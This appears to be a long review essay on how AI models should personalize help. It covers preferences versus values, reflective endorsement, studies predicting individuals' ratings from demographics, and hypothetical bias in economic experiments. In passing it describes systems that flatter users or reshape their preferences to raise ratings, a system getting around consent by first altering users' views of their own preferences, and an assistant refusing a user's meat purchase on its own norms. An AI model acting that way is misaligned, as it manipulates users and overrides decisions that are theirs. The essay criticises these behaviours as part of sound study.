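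Formally, a preference is only an ordering of two options, so the nurse's preference for staying over moving doesn't include her reason. Suppose a third job comes up in a town twenty minutes from her parents. She should hear about it if she wanted to stay because of her parents, but it is no better than the job she turned down if she wanted to stay because she hates moving house. Her earlier choice fits both reasons, so an assistant that stored only the choice would have to guess whether to mention the new job.

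Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three stages. A person first *evaluates* the options by several separate standards, which for the nurse might be pay, closeness to family and the kind of patients she would see. She then *commensurates* the standards, weighing them against one another in her particular situation, and finally *decides*. The second stage can fail. In one of their examples, someone must choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. That person may prefer neither option without being indifferent, since an extra fifty dollars a month on one side doesn't decide the choice for them, as it would if they were indifferent.

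A reward model that gives each option a single number can represent a preference or a tie, but it can't represent a gap, where a person neither prefers one option nor values the two equally. Such gaps seem to be common. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two decision experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half of the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference can't accommodate.

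Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a place for learning preferences in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. In preference fine-tuning, raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that companies are in effect already training models to meet the standards of a role, and want this made explicit. They argue that a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know the person's values, helps with a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, puts the person's values ahead of a passing request when they conflict, and respects other people. Everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate the standard.

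One technical reply comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which points out that reward functions can encode any desired behavior, even if they are an awkward way to encode norms. This answers a complaint about what reward functions can express, but it doesn't help a designer choose which behavior to encode.

A better reply, based on authority, is that the nurse's preference is her own conclusion, even if she built it out of reasons, whereas other people write the standards for a role. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes a personal assistant that won't let its user buy meat because that would violate the assistant's norms. The user then lives under a standard they don't accept. Whether this is coercion depends on background conditions, according to the paper, but if it is, the coercer is whoever set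 the norms.

*Respect for what?* gives the reply a firmer basis. Grill treats a preference as a person's overall evaluation, whatever mix of principle, prudence and impulse produced it, and argues that other people owe it some respect without first checking how the person formed it. They owe more respect to preferences that are informed and coherent. They also owe some respect to choices, even mistaken ones, because people act in the world through their choices and take responsibility for them.

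Zhi-Xuan and colleagues seem right that an assistant needs to know the nurse's reasons, because without them it will generalize badly from her choices. But it doesn't follow that the assistant may overrule her once she has weighed those reasons, and the assistant they describe as good would leave the decision to her. The meat case is harder for them, because a negotiated standard, though fairer, can still bind a user who lost the negotiation.

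### Reflective endorsement and its critics

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* offers a way to criticize someone's desires without applying an outside standard. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is stronger, because the person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

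Frankfurt compares three addicts. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to abstain rather than on his craving. The willing addict wants to act on the craving and, as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains, would try to get it back if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton," has no view about which desire he should act on. If all three take the drug every day, their behavioral records are identical, and a system that tracked behavior would supply all of them. Only the unwilling addict could object that the system had served a desire he rejects.

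But in 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson objected that it isn't obvious why a desire should gain authority by being about another desire. Some second-order desires come from shame, as when a gay man raised to despise his own sexuality wishes he had different desires. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) caution in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that a weak preference about one's preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. Second-order desires therefore need scrutiny too, which is why reflective endorsement requires information and time as well as an ideal preference.

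Ideal-advisor theories are attempts to specify what that scrutiny should involve. They are related to the ideal-observer theories that Roderick Firth and Richard Brandt developed in the 1950s. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, what is good for you is what you would want your actual self to want if you were fully informed and rational. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler with an upset stomach who craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would know this and would want him to want clear fluids. The theory relies on the informed Lonnie's advice because his desires for himself may differ from it. He would have no use for a guidebook, for example, but would want the actual Lonnie to read one.

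Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest approximating such an advisor by modeling people as reasoners with limited time and computing power. A system could then give more weight to decisions that followed longer deliberation, and infer what a person would want if they thought harder. This approach can go wrong in several ways.

People may reach different conclusions depending on how they reflect. The usual conditions for reflection are calm, full information, freedom from pressure and enough time. Franklin and colleagues observe that choosing these conditions already expresses a preference about preferences, since some people feel that their true wishes come out in the more emotional parts of their lives. The nurse might decide to move after a weekend walking around the new city, but to stay after a weekend at her parents' table. A defender can answer in the spirit of Bernheim and Rangel's welfare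 economics, by trusting a conclusion that all reasonable ways of reflecting support and leaving the decision to the person when they lead to different conclusions. But reflective endorsement may then give no guidance on the choices where people most want advice.

Another objection to relying on the idealized self comes from Connie Rosati, who argued in 1995 that a person who had really taken in every life open to them would be so changed that their verdict might have no authority over their actual self. If the nurse knew firsthand what it is like to be a surgeon, a nun and a mother of four, she might find her present worries trivial. This is a strong objection to requiring full information, but a much weaker one to requiring only adequate information and time, especially if the actual nurse must be able to hear the reasons and recognize them as her own.

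The most serious worry about acting on what users would agree to after reflection is the power it gives the system, which can treat every protest as a sign that the user hasn't reflected enough. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that anyone who claims to speak for people's "real" selves can ignore what they say. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which advocates AI that supports human flourishing, leaves open when a system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define it.

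A case from John Stuart Mill, which Grill discusses, suggests a limit. Mill says a bystander may seize someone about to cross an unsafe bridge and turn them back, but only if there is no time to warn them, since they don't want to fall into the river. An assistant talking to a nurse about a job offer has plenty of time to warn her, so a model of what she would decide on reflection is best used to work out what to tell or ask her. Her actual verdict can then decide the matter, and can show that the model was wrong. This reduces the assistant's power but doesn't remove it, because the assistant still selects what she hears.

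### Two uses of groups

Political theorists have long debated whether people need representatives who resemble them. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin distinguished *standing for* people, by sharing their characteristics, from *acting for* them. A parliament can match the population's mix of ages and occupations and still neglect its interests. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), Jane Mansbridge answered with a "contingent yes." Shared experience helps when a group has reason to distrust outsiders and so doesn't speak freely to them. It also helps when the group's interests are "uncrystallized," meaning not yet formed into clear positions on the political agenda, because a representative with the same experiences can recognize new issues as they come up.

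Pooling everyone's judgments can drown out the people an issue affects. Gârbacea gives an example in which 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like caveats, so training on the average produces directness for everybody. More seriously, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that if most raters don't notice an antisemitic trope, a model trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest selecting the raters whom the harm would affect most directly, partly because those people tend to know more about it. Li describes a study by Bergman and colleagues in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI, and the rules they discussed differed from those of developers. Li warns that such consultation puts the work on the communities themselves and may go best for those that already have the institutions to organize it.

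Group membership can also indicate shared circumstances. A foreign nurse may need a visa before she can take a job, whatever she values, and an assistant that overlooked this would give her bad advice.

Protective rules for minors apply regardless of what a particular fifteen-year-old wants, and many fifteen-year-olds want exactly what the rules forbid. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a system in ChatGPT that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and patterns of use. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence, sexual role play and material that promotes extreme dieting. It also applies these stricter settings when the company isn't confident of the user's age. An adult whom the system has misjudged can restore full access by verifying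 their age, for instance with a selfie. The rule protects a group, but applying it means inferring from behavior whether an individual belongs to that group, which reduces users' privacy and inconveniences some adults.

When the assistant started telling the childless nurse about schools, it was guessing from her demographic group. Such guesses fail people who differ from their group, the very people personalization was supposed to help. They also raise concerns beyond accuracy. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argued in 2013 that treating people as individuals means giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have shaped their own lives. This permits the use of statistics, but not as a replacement for what the person has said and done. The nurse's note about family and time, unlike her age, is evidence of this kind. Demographic guessing also gives companies a reason to collect or infer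 sensitive facts, such as religion or health, that a user may have chosen not to mention.

Mansbridge's argument supports including nurses, Muslims or people over eighty on the panel when a company writes rules for everyone. Panelists from the same group can disagree with one another, and none of them has to be typical. The argument doesn't justify assuming that the next Muslim user wants what the Muslim panelists wanted, but the objection to stereotyping is no reason to leave these groups off the panel. A company could therefore use demographics extensively when recruiting raters and hardly at all when answering a user.

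### When the system changes the person

*Constructive Alignment* challenges an assumption behind the arguments so far, that the user's preferences exist before the system tries to serve them. It begins by observing that YouTube's recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over one weekend. People also often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak.

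Suppose the nurse rates careful answers 6 out of 10 and flattering ones 5, and that a month of flattery would change those ratings to 4 and 9. If the designer judges the system by her ratings at the end of the month, flattery wins, because she would rate it 9, whereas after a month of careful answers she would still rate those 6. By her original ratings, flattery loses, 5 to 6. Now suppose the choice is between pop songs she already likes, which she rates 6, and string quartets, which she rates 5, and that a month of quartets would change those ratings to 4 and 9. Many people would now side with the later ratings, even though the scores are the same as before, because she has learned to hear something she couldn't hear before.

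This is a problem for all three targets. A system that tracks revealed preferences can raise its score by changing her instead of serving her better. If it tracks stated values and asks her again, it may have influenced her answer. If it never asks again, it keeps following a note that may no longer reflect her values. Group averages are harder to change, but a system with hundreds of millions of users could change them, and showing every 34-year-old woman the same things might make those women more like the average it started from.

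A blanket ban on influencing preferences would be a mistake. Schools try to instill fairness, and doctors help smokers to want cigarettes less. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose penalizing a recommender for shifting preferences further than a random selection of items would have. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* objects that some users welcome the shift. For example, one of its authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, while someone else may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, which the paper calls a guilty pleasure. To separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, the system has to know what people think of their own preferences.

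People also have preferences about how their preferences change, which Franklin and colleagues call *preference-change preferences*. Someone may be glad to acquire a taste by learning or practice but object to acquiring it through subliminal techniques, which would leave them unable to understand why they have it. The quartets differ from the flattery in this respect, because the nurse could know in advance what a month of quartets was meant to do and agree to it, whereas flattery tends to stop working once the user knows it is a technique.

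The mushroom paper suggests asking for consent before a recommendation that is likely to change someone, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It also acknowledges that a system could get around this safeguard by first changing what users think of their own preferences and then obtaining their sincere consent. People's views about their own preferences are probably more stable than the preferences themselves. Walking past a fast-food restaurant changes what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change both. Consent is therefore most meaningful when given before the influence starts.

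Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify a remaining case, in which people change through drift, or by choosing a new way of life, and end up no better informed than before. Philosophers have no agreed way to weigh the earlier self against the later one. Preferences about change don't determine which self a system should serve, and work better as a constraint on the methods it may use.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

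Anthropic wrote reflective endorsement into the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. The company asks Claude to care about users' long-term well-being, and notes that technology can easily serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. It judges whether dependence on Claude is acceptable by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude can just write the code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming, but should give a different kind of help to someone who has said they want to improve. Anthropic also tells Claude not to optimize for engagement, and wants it to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is.

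The document also addresses the worry about power. It warns against paternalism, asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and treats any influence Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign of manipulation.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec stays closer to the first two targets on Gabriel's list. It ranks instructions by who gave them, and the model should follow their spirit as well as their letter, considering the user's underlying goals. Separate rules exclude particular ways of exploiting the user by barring the model from sycophancy and from adopting goals of its own, such as earning revenue for OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section under which the model should support users' ties to other people, even when a user treats the model as a companion. For teenagers, the company puts safety ahead of its other goals,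 whatever the teenager would prefer.

OpenAI's prohibitions are easier to check because an evaluator can look for flattery in a transcript. Anthropic's test covers cases that no one wrote a rule for, but Claude has to judge what a particular user would endorse, often from a few lines of conversation.

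## Survey and rating data: predicting one person's judgments

When a model has only a few lines of conversation with a user, it may guess the user's views from what similar people tend to think. Researchers can use survey and rating datasets to measure how accurate such guesses are, because these datasets record many people's answers along with facts such as age, gender and ethnicity.

### Group differences and individual guesses

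Suppose 60% of group A and 45% of an equally large group B say yes to a question. If a survey asked 1,000 people from each group, the gap would be nearly seven times its standard error, far too large to be due to chance.

If you don't know a person's group, the best guess at their answer is yes, which will be right 52.5% of the time. If you do know it, the best guess is yes for A and no for B, which will be right for about 60% of A and 55% of B, or 57.5% overall. Although the difference between the groups is indisputable, knowing a person's group improves accuracy by only five percentage points.

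To find how much of the variance in answers the group explains, count a yes as 1 and a no as 0. Each group's average lies 0.075 from the overall average of 0.525, so the share is

$$\frac{0.075^2}{0.525 \times 0.475} \approx 0.023,$$

or about 2%. The other 98% is variation among people in the same group. Two random members of A give the same answer 52% of the time, hardly more often than a member of A and a member of B (49%).

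An assistant that assumes every member of B would answer no will be wrong about 45% of them. Inferring something about a person from their group's average is an error social scientists call the ecological fallacy.

Real surveys look much like the invented one. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports regressions that predict answers to 42 European Social Survey questions from age, gender, education, income and left-right self-placement. Within a country, the median correlation between prediction and answer was 0.21, so these predictors explained about 4% of the variance. The highest correlation was 0.47, or 22% of the variance, for a question about how people feel about their household income, and income was itself one of the predictors.

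Ratings of AI answers also differ between groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant scored five answers to prompts about gender on toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness, sensitivity and stereotypical bias. The answers came from a model without safety filtering. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants. People aged 51 to 60 found them 40.6% less helpful than younger people did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, which models the odds of a higher rating, so they are not shares of the five-point scale.

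Members of the same group still disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For toxicity ratings, it was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, and it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Answers had only about three raters on average, yet in 85% of cases the raters didn't all give the same score. So the group differences are a weak basis for predicting what a particular man will find toxic.

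### Training a model on group labels

Demographic traits might predict a person's ratings better in combination, or for particular texts, than any single trait does on average. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States, who had judged short texts or conversations for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. One version was given only the text. Others were also given the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), a unique ID number for the rater, or both.

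Demographics somewhat improved the model's predictions of how raters in its training data would judge new texts, and a rater's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number made no substantial difference. For raters who were not in the training data, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

The researchers then worked out why demographics had seemed to help with familiar raters. If the data contain only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, those four facts identify her, and the model can use them to learn her personal habits. The gains were largest for raters with a unique combination of attributes, and there was no consistent gain for raters who shared a common combination. Testing a model only on familiar raters can therefore make it seem to have learned about groups when it has learned about individuals.

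Fleisig and colleagues got a different result in 2023. Demographics improved their predictions of individual ratings, while rater ID numbers made the predictions worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that differences in datasets and model designs may explain the conflicting results. Their evidence comes mainly from one model family and covers only four attributes.

### Past ratings, value profiles and demographics on one scale

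*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares how well a person's judgments can be predicted from their demographics, a sample of their ratings, or a value profile that a model wrote after reading that sample. It uses six datasets and tests only on raters who were new to the model.

For each dataset, they put half the raters in a training set and half in a test set. They also divided each rater's ratings, keeping some as information about the rater and the rest as answers to predict. Then they trained Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, to predict those answers from the item and one kind of information about the rater. They trained another copy on the items alone. Let $y_{ij}$ be rater $i$'s judgment of item $x_j$, and $g(r_i)$ the information about the rater. The usable information is

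$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\log p_g\big(y_{ij} \mid x_j, g(r_i)\big) - \log p_{\varnothing}\big(y_{ij} \mid x_j\big)\Big],$$

where the sum runs over the $N$ ratings in the test set, $p_g$ is the model with information about the rater, and $p_\varnothing$ is the model without it. A model's loss on a rating is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer, so the formula measures how much the average loss drops on held-out ratings. The unit is the nat. In the example with groups A and B, knowing someone's group is worth 0.011 nats.

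| Dataset | What the raters judged | Raters | Demographics | Inferred value profile | Past ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US opinion questions | 10,000 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Hate speech | 864 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 |
| DICES | Toxicity of conversations | 160 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 |
| ValuePrism | Morality of actions | 4,500 (not people) | none recorded | 0.286 | 0.305 |
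| Habermas-Likert | UK opinion questions | 259 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 |
| PRISM | AI answers | 1,400 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.009 |

The last column gives the result for the largest sample of past ratings the model could see (8 to 32 ratings). Habermas-Likert and PRISM each supplied fewer than 10,000 ratings, and their results are too noisy to rank the three kinds of information.

Past ratings best predicted a person's judgments of hate speech and toxicity, followed by value profiles, with demographics far behind. Eighteen facts about a hate-speech rater, including whether the person had been a target of toxic comments, together provided 0.003 nats of predictive information, while a single past rating provided 0.016. Accuracy differed less, rising from 70.5% with no information about the rater to 70.7% with demographics, 74.8% with a profile and 76.3% with past ratings. Most of the predictability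 comes from the comment itself, and even with past ratings, nearly a quarter of the predictions were wrong.

In the four large datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved from 71% (DICES) to 94% (ValuePrism) of the usable information in the ratings behind them. When smaller Gemma models wrote the profiles, predictions of toxicity ratings were worse with the profiles than with no information, so the method depends heavily on the model that writes the profile.

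Political opinion surveys are an exception to the order. In OpinionQA, eleven demographic variables beat the profile slightly, and the model needed more than eight of a person's past answers to outperform them. Most of their predictive power came from political variables. Ideology alone was worth 0.091 nats and party 0.069, while race was worth 0.004 and sex, education and income 0.002 each. The dataset classes ideology as a demographic variable, but describing oneself as conservative is close to stating a value, so part of this success comes from stated values.

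People may fall into a few groups that are not demographic. Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters by which of a few profiles best predicted their ratings. For OpinionQA, this put most liberals and conservatives into separate clusters, though the procedure had no data on politics. For DICES, two clusters, roughly the tolerant and the sensitive, kept 60% of the usable information. When raters were sorted into four clusters instead, each cluster was spread almost evenly across gender, age, race, education and country.

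None of this tests the values that people state. The model that wrote the profiles was told to list values a rater "may have", with the instruction "It is okay to be speculative as long as you are exhaustive." A profile is therefore a guess about the reasons behind someone's ratings, and several sets of values could explain the same ratings. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that letting people create their own profiles, for example through interviews, may be better.

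Two of the datasets come a little closer to stated values. In PRISM, the variables the study treats as demographics include participants' survey answers about what they want from an AI model. On their own, these variables improved predictions by 0.004 nats, too little to distinguish from zero in such a small dataset. In ValuePrism, each "rater" is a value, right or duty, such as individual liberty, and the rating is a judgment of what it implies for an action. Naming the value improved predictions by 0.358 nats, compared with 0.286 for the inferred profile. Although no person stated these values, predictions are evidently worse when a model has to infer a value than when it is told.

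### Stated answers to a value survey

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, used self-reported answers from the World Values Survey, which asks people in more than 70 countries about subjects such as religion, trust, work and politics. They turned 253 of its questions into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death," and called the resulting dataset of 93,000 people's answers IndieValueCatalog. A model receives up to 200 of one person's statements and must pick that person's answers to 39 other questions.

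GPT-4o picked correctly 54.8% of the time with no information about the person, 60.3% with demographics alone, 60.6% with 50 statements and 63.5% with 200. Adding demographics to the statements did not significantly improve accuracy.

In these figures, GPT-4o did about as well with a person's demographics as with 50 statements, but the two may not be equally informative, because its scores also reflect how poorly it used the information. Always picking the most common answer worldwide, regardless of the individual, scores 65.0%, better than GPT-4o with 200 statements. On finer-grained answers, which separate "very secure" from "quite secure", GPT-4o did better with demographics (40.7%) than with 200 statements (35.6%), and the most common answer beat both at 48.7%.

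The comparison is fairer after training. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on other people's answers, reached 67.4% accuracy from demographics and 73.5% from statements, which was 2.5 and 8.5 percentage points better than always picking the most common answer. A simple statistical method that took the majority answer among the people whose answers overlapped most with the person's own did about as well as the trained model did from statements, with 73.7% accuracy.

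More recent models have the same trouble without further training. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares four language models with a simple lookup of how people with the same demographics answered. On the General Social Survey, an American survey, the lookup correctly predicted 58.9% of individual answers and none of the models beat it, while logistic regression reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, all four models did worse than the lookup. Demographics may therefore still be useful when a model prompted with them predicts poorly, since a regression may use the same information to predict better.

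*ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested what demographics add with and without a person's stated answers. The study covered 480 World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries. Language models, each responsible for one area such as religion or migration, summarized each respondent's answers as a prose profile. Another model then used the profile to fill in the questionnaire again, and an answer counted as correct if it leaned the same way as the respondent's own.

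The model was right 90.8% of the time with the full profile and 90.5% without the demographic part. This mostly tests reading comprehension, because the profile already summarizes the answers. When the researchers removed everything about the area they were testing, accuracy fell to 57.4%, and to 54.8% when they also removed demographics. Demographics therefore added 0.3 points when the model had the person's relevant views and 2.6 points when it had to infer them.

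An assistant in its first conversation with the nurse is in the second situation. Her age and occupation may slightly improve its guesses about her, but they add very little about family once she has written that she puts it first. The fall from 91% to 57% is also a reason not to infer much from her note about subjects it doesn't cover. A person's views on a dozen other subjects were a poor guide to their view on a new one, and her note covers only family, time and the kind of nursing she likes.

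These studies have an advantage over an assistant because each person answered the clue questions and the test questions in the same survey, so a habit such as agreeing with most statements helps the prediction. The studies also predict survey answers from other survey answers. Whether stated values predict someone's ratings of an assistant's advice is a harder question, and PRISM's 0.004-nat result provides hardly any evidence on it.

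### What models do with a group label

Guessing each person's answer as accurately as possible gives a badly distorted picture of the group. In the example with groups A and B, the most accurate method is to guess yes for everyone in A and no for everyone in B, which turns a gap of 15 percentage points into a gap of 100.

Language models often produce this distortion when they simulate people. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) describes a model that predicted demographic groups' stances on political issues well. But when asked to answer as one individual at a time, it tended to give the most probable response, often with little or no variation. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) reports that simulated people's attitudes to retirement and spending were similarly uniform when the model had only their demographics, and more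 varied when it also had each real person's answers to other survey questions. According to *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026), several current methods still understate how widely people's answers to the World Values Survey vary, though the new method it proposes comes closer.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, call this effect flattening. They attribute it to training, which rewards models for producing the most likely continuation of a text. They also describe a related problem, misportrayal. Most online text doesn't reveal who wrote it, and when a text does name a group, the author may well be an outsider. A model answering as a blind person may therefore reproduce what sighted people imagine about blindness. When the researchers had GPT-4 discuss immigration as a person with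 impaired vision, its response included "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border."

To measure misportrayal, researchers collected answers from 3,200 people. Some spoke about their own group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers compared both sets of answers with those of four models from 2023, using six measures of similarity. On questions about what it is like to belong to a group, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 of 24 for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for White people. They found no such effect on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic. They limit their argument to models trained to predict online text.

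Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, does not remove the problem and may make it worse. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate texts with and without a description of the rater, and compared the predictions with real ratings by people who fit the description. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found Reddit comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater. Describing the rater as Black raised the tuned models' ratings by 0.080, so the models exaggerated a real difference. Women's ratings were within 0.003 of the average, but describing the rater as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian raters found workplace emails slightly less polite than average, but describing the rater as Asian raised the models' politeness ratings.

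When the prompt included a demographic label, models without instruction tuning came closer to every group's real ratings. Instruction-tuned models came closer to the ratings of White raters and men, but moved further from those of Black raters, Asian raters and women. Larger models did not use the label any better. A company that adds demographics to its prompts to serve minorities better could therefore serve them worse, although only trials with real users would show how they judge the resulting answers.

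The wording of the prompt also affects how closely a model's answers match real ones. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares three ways of mentioning a country in a prompt, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey. Four models answered for 13 combinations of language and country, and the researchers measured how far the answers were from that country's real answers on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's baseline distance was about 0.34. It hardly changed (0.336) when the prompt mentioned that the user was from the country, but fell to 0.313 when the prompt asked the model to answer as a person from there, and to 0.270 when it asked the model to predict how such a person would answer.

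Forecasting also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by about 0.02 with each of the three wordings. The gains were mainly on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and the models still had difficulty with trust in institutions and with democracy.

GPT-5.4 evidently contains more information about a country's opinions than it uses when a user merely lives there. That may be the right behavior, since the user hasn't asked for the typical local answer. Even a good forecast of a country's opinions doesn't show how this user's opinions differ from those of other people there. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, the correlation within a country between a Qwen model's simulated answers and real individuals' answers averaged 0.027, far below the 0.21 typical of the regressions. The correlation was negative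 for 11 of the 42 questions.

### Predicted answers and considered ones

All these studies score a prediction against the answer a person gave. If a rater was tired, misread the comment or had never thought about the question, that answer still counts as correct. A model can therefore score better by predicting a person's mistakes, provided the person makes them regularly.

As a step toward reflection, Sorensen and colleagues propose showing people their inferred profiles and letting them change what they don't endorse. Suppose a model concludes from the nurse's ratings that she values agreement and encouragement. That line might predict her next rating very well, but she might delete it as soon as she saw it. The researchers didn't show raters their profiles and leave the question of how well people feel represented by them to future work.

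Reflection could even reverse the ranking of the signals. Suppose the nurse answers 100 yes-or-no questions quickly, then reconsiders them for a week and changes 20 of her answers. Her past ratings predict 75 of the quick answers, including 15 of the 20 she later changes. Her stated values predict only 70, including 5 of those 20. Because each question has only two possible answers, a signal that wrongly predicted an answer she changed matches her new one. Her past ratings therefore match 65 of her considered answers (60 kept and 5 changed), while her stated values match 80 (65 kept and 15 changed). These numbers are invented, and reflection might favor the ratings instead. Finding out would require the reconsidered answers, which none of these studies collected.

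## Economic experiments: what people say against what they choose

People lose nothing by being careless when they fill in a values survey or rate an AI's answer. Economists distrust answers given with nothing at stake, but they often have to ask what people would pay for something no shop sells, such as a clean coastline. Since a 1972 paper by Bohm, they have also compared what people say they would pay with what they do pay when the money is real. They call the difference *hypothetical bias*.

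### Ways of asking

*Contingent valuation* asks people directly what something is worth to them. *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) describes how lawyers struggled to value the cleanup of the Alaskan coast after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. A survey can leave the amount open ("What is the most you would pay in extra tax to protect this bay?") or name a price and ask for a yes or no. An open question gets more information from each person, since a yes at $40 shows only that the bay is worth at least $40 to them.

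In a *conjoint task*, people choose between options described by several attributes, which researchers vary at random. The nurse from the earlier examples might see two job offers that differ in pay, shifts and distance from her parents. Suppose that, over many such pairs, an extra $5,000 a year makes respondents 10 percentage points more likely to pick an offer, and an extra half hour's drive to their parents makes them 10 points less likely to pick it. Their choices then imply that avoiding the extra drive is worth about $5,000 a year to them, although nobody asked them to name a figure.

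Neither method gives people a reason to be exact, but a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964 does. A participant writes down the most she would pay for a mug, and a computer then draws a random price, say between $0 and $20. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the mug at that price. If it is higher, she doesn't buy it.

Suppose the mug is worth $10 to her. If she bids $14, the extra $4 matters only when the price falls between $10 and $14, and then it hurts her, because she might pay $13 for a $10 mug. If she bids $6, she misses every price between $6 and $10, including the chance to buy for $7 and come out $3 ahead. When all prices from $0 to $20 are equally likely, her average gain from a bid of $b$ dollars is

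$$\frac{1}{20}\int_0^b (10-p)\,dp = \frac{10b - b^2/2}{20}.$$

That comes to $2.50 for a bid of $10, $2.10 for a bid of either $6 or $14, and nothing for a bid of $20. Other price distributions would change these amounts, but none would make another bid better than $10, because her bid affects only whether she buys, not the price.

She does have to understand this. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott tried the procedure on a card that participants could exchange for $2. Everyone should value the card at $2, but the procedure produced a different value, an error Cason and Plott traced to participants who had misunderstood the rules. Some apparently thought they were in an ordinary auction, where your own bid sets the price. In the mug example, someone who believed that would expect to gain $(10-b)$ with probability $b/20$, and would do best to bid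 $5, half of what the mug is worth to her. *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (Bull, Courty and colleagues, 2019) broadly replicated the result. People can therefore make mistakes even when real money gives them a reason to be accurate.

### How far stated amounts exceed payments

List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experiments and found that people overstate what they would pay by an average factor of about three. However, a few extreme results can produce an average that high.

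Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, kept only studies that used the same method for the stated and the real amounts, which left 83 comparisons from 28 studies. On average, the stated amount was 2.6 times the real one, but the median ratio was only 1.35. The ratio averaged 10.3 in the ten most extreme comparisons and 1.54 in the other 73. So people who would pay $10 typically say they would pay about $13.50, but in the extreme cases they say about $100. Murphy and colleagues could find no pattern that explained those cases.

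Later work found a smaller average gap than List and Gallet did. Penn and Hu (2018) covered 131 studies in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, and Crane reports that stated spending in them was almost twice real spending. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* also finds a factor of two, using 462 observations from 87 studies. The gap may be much smaller for consumer goods. Schmidt and Bijmolt put it at 21% in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*.

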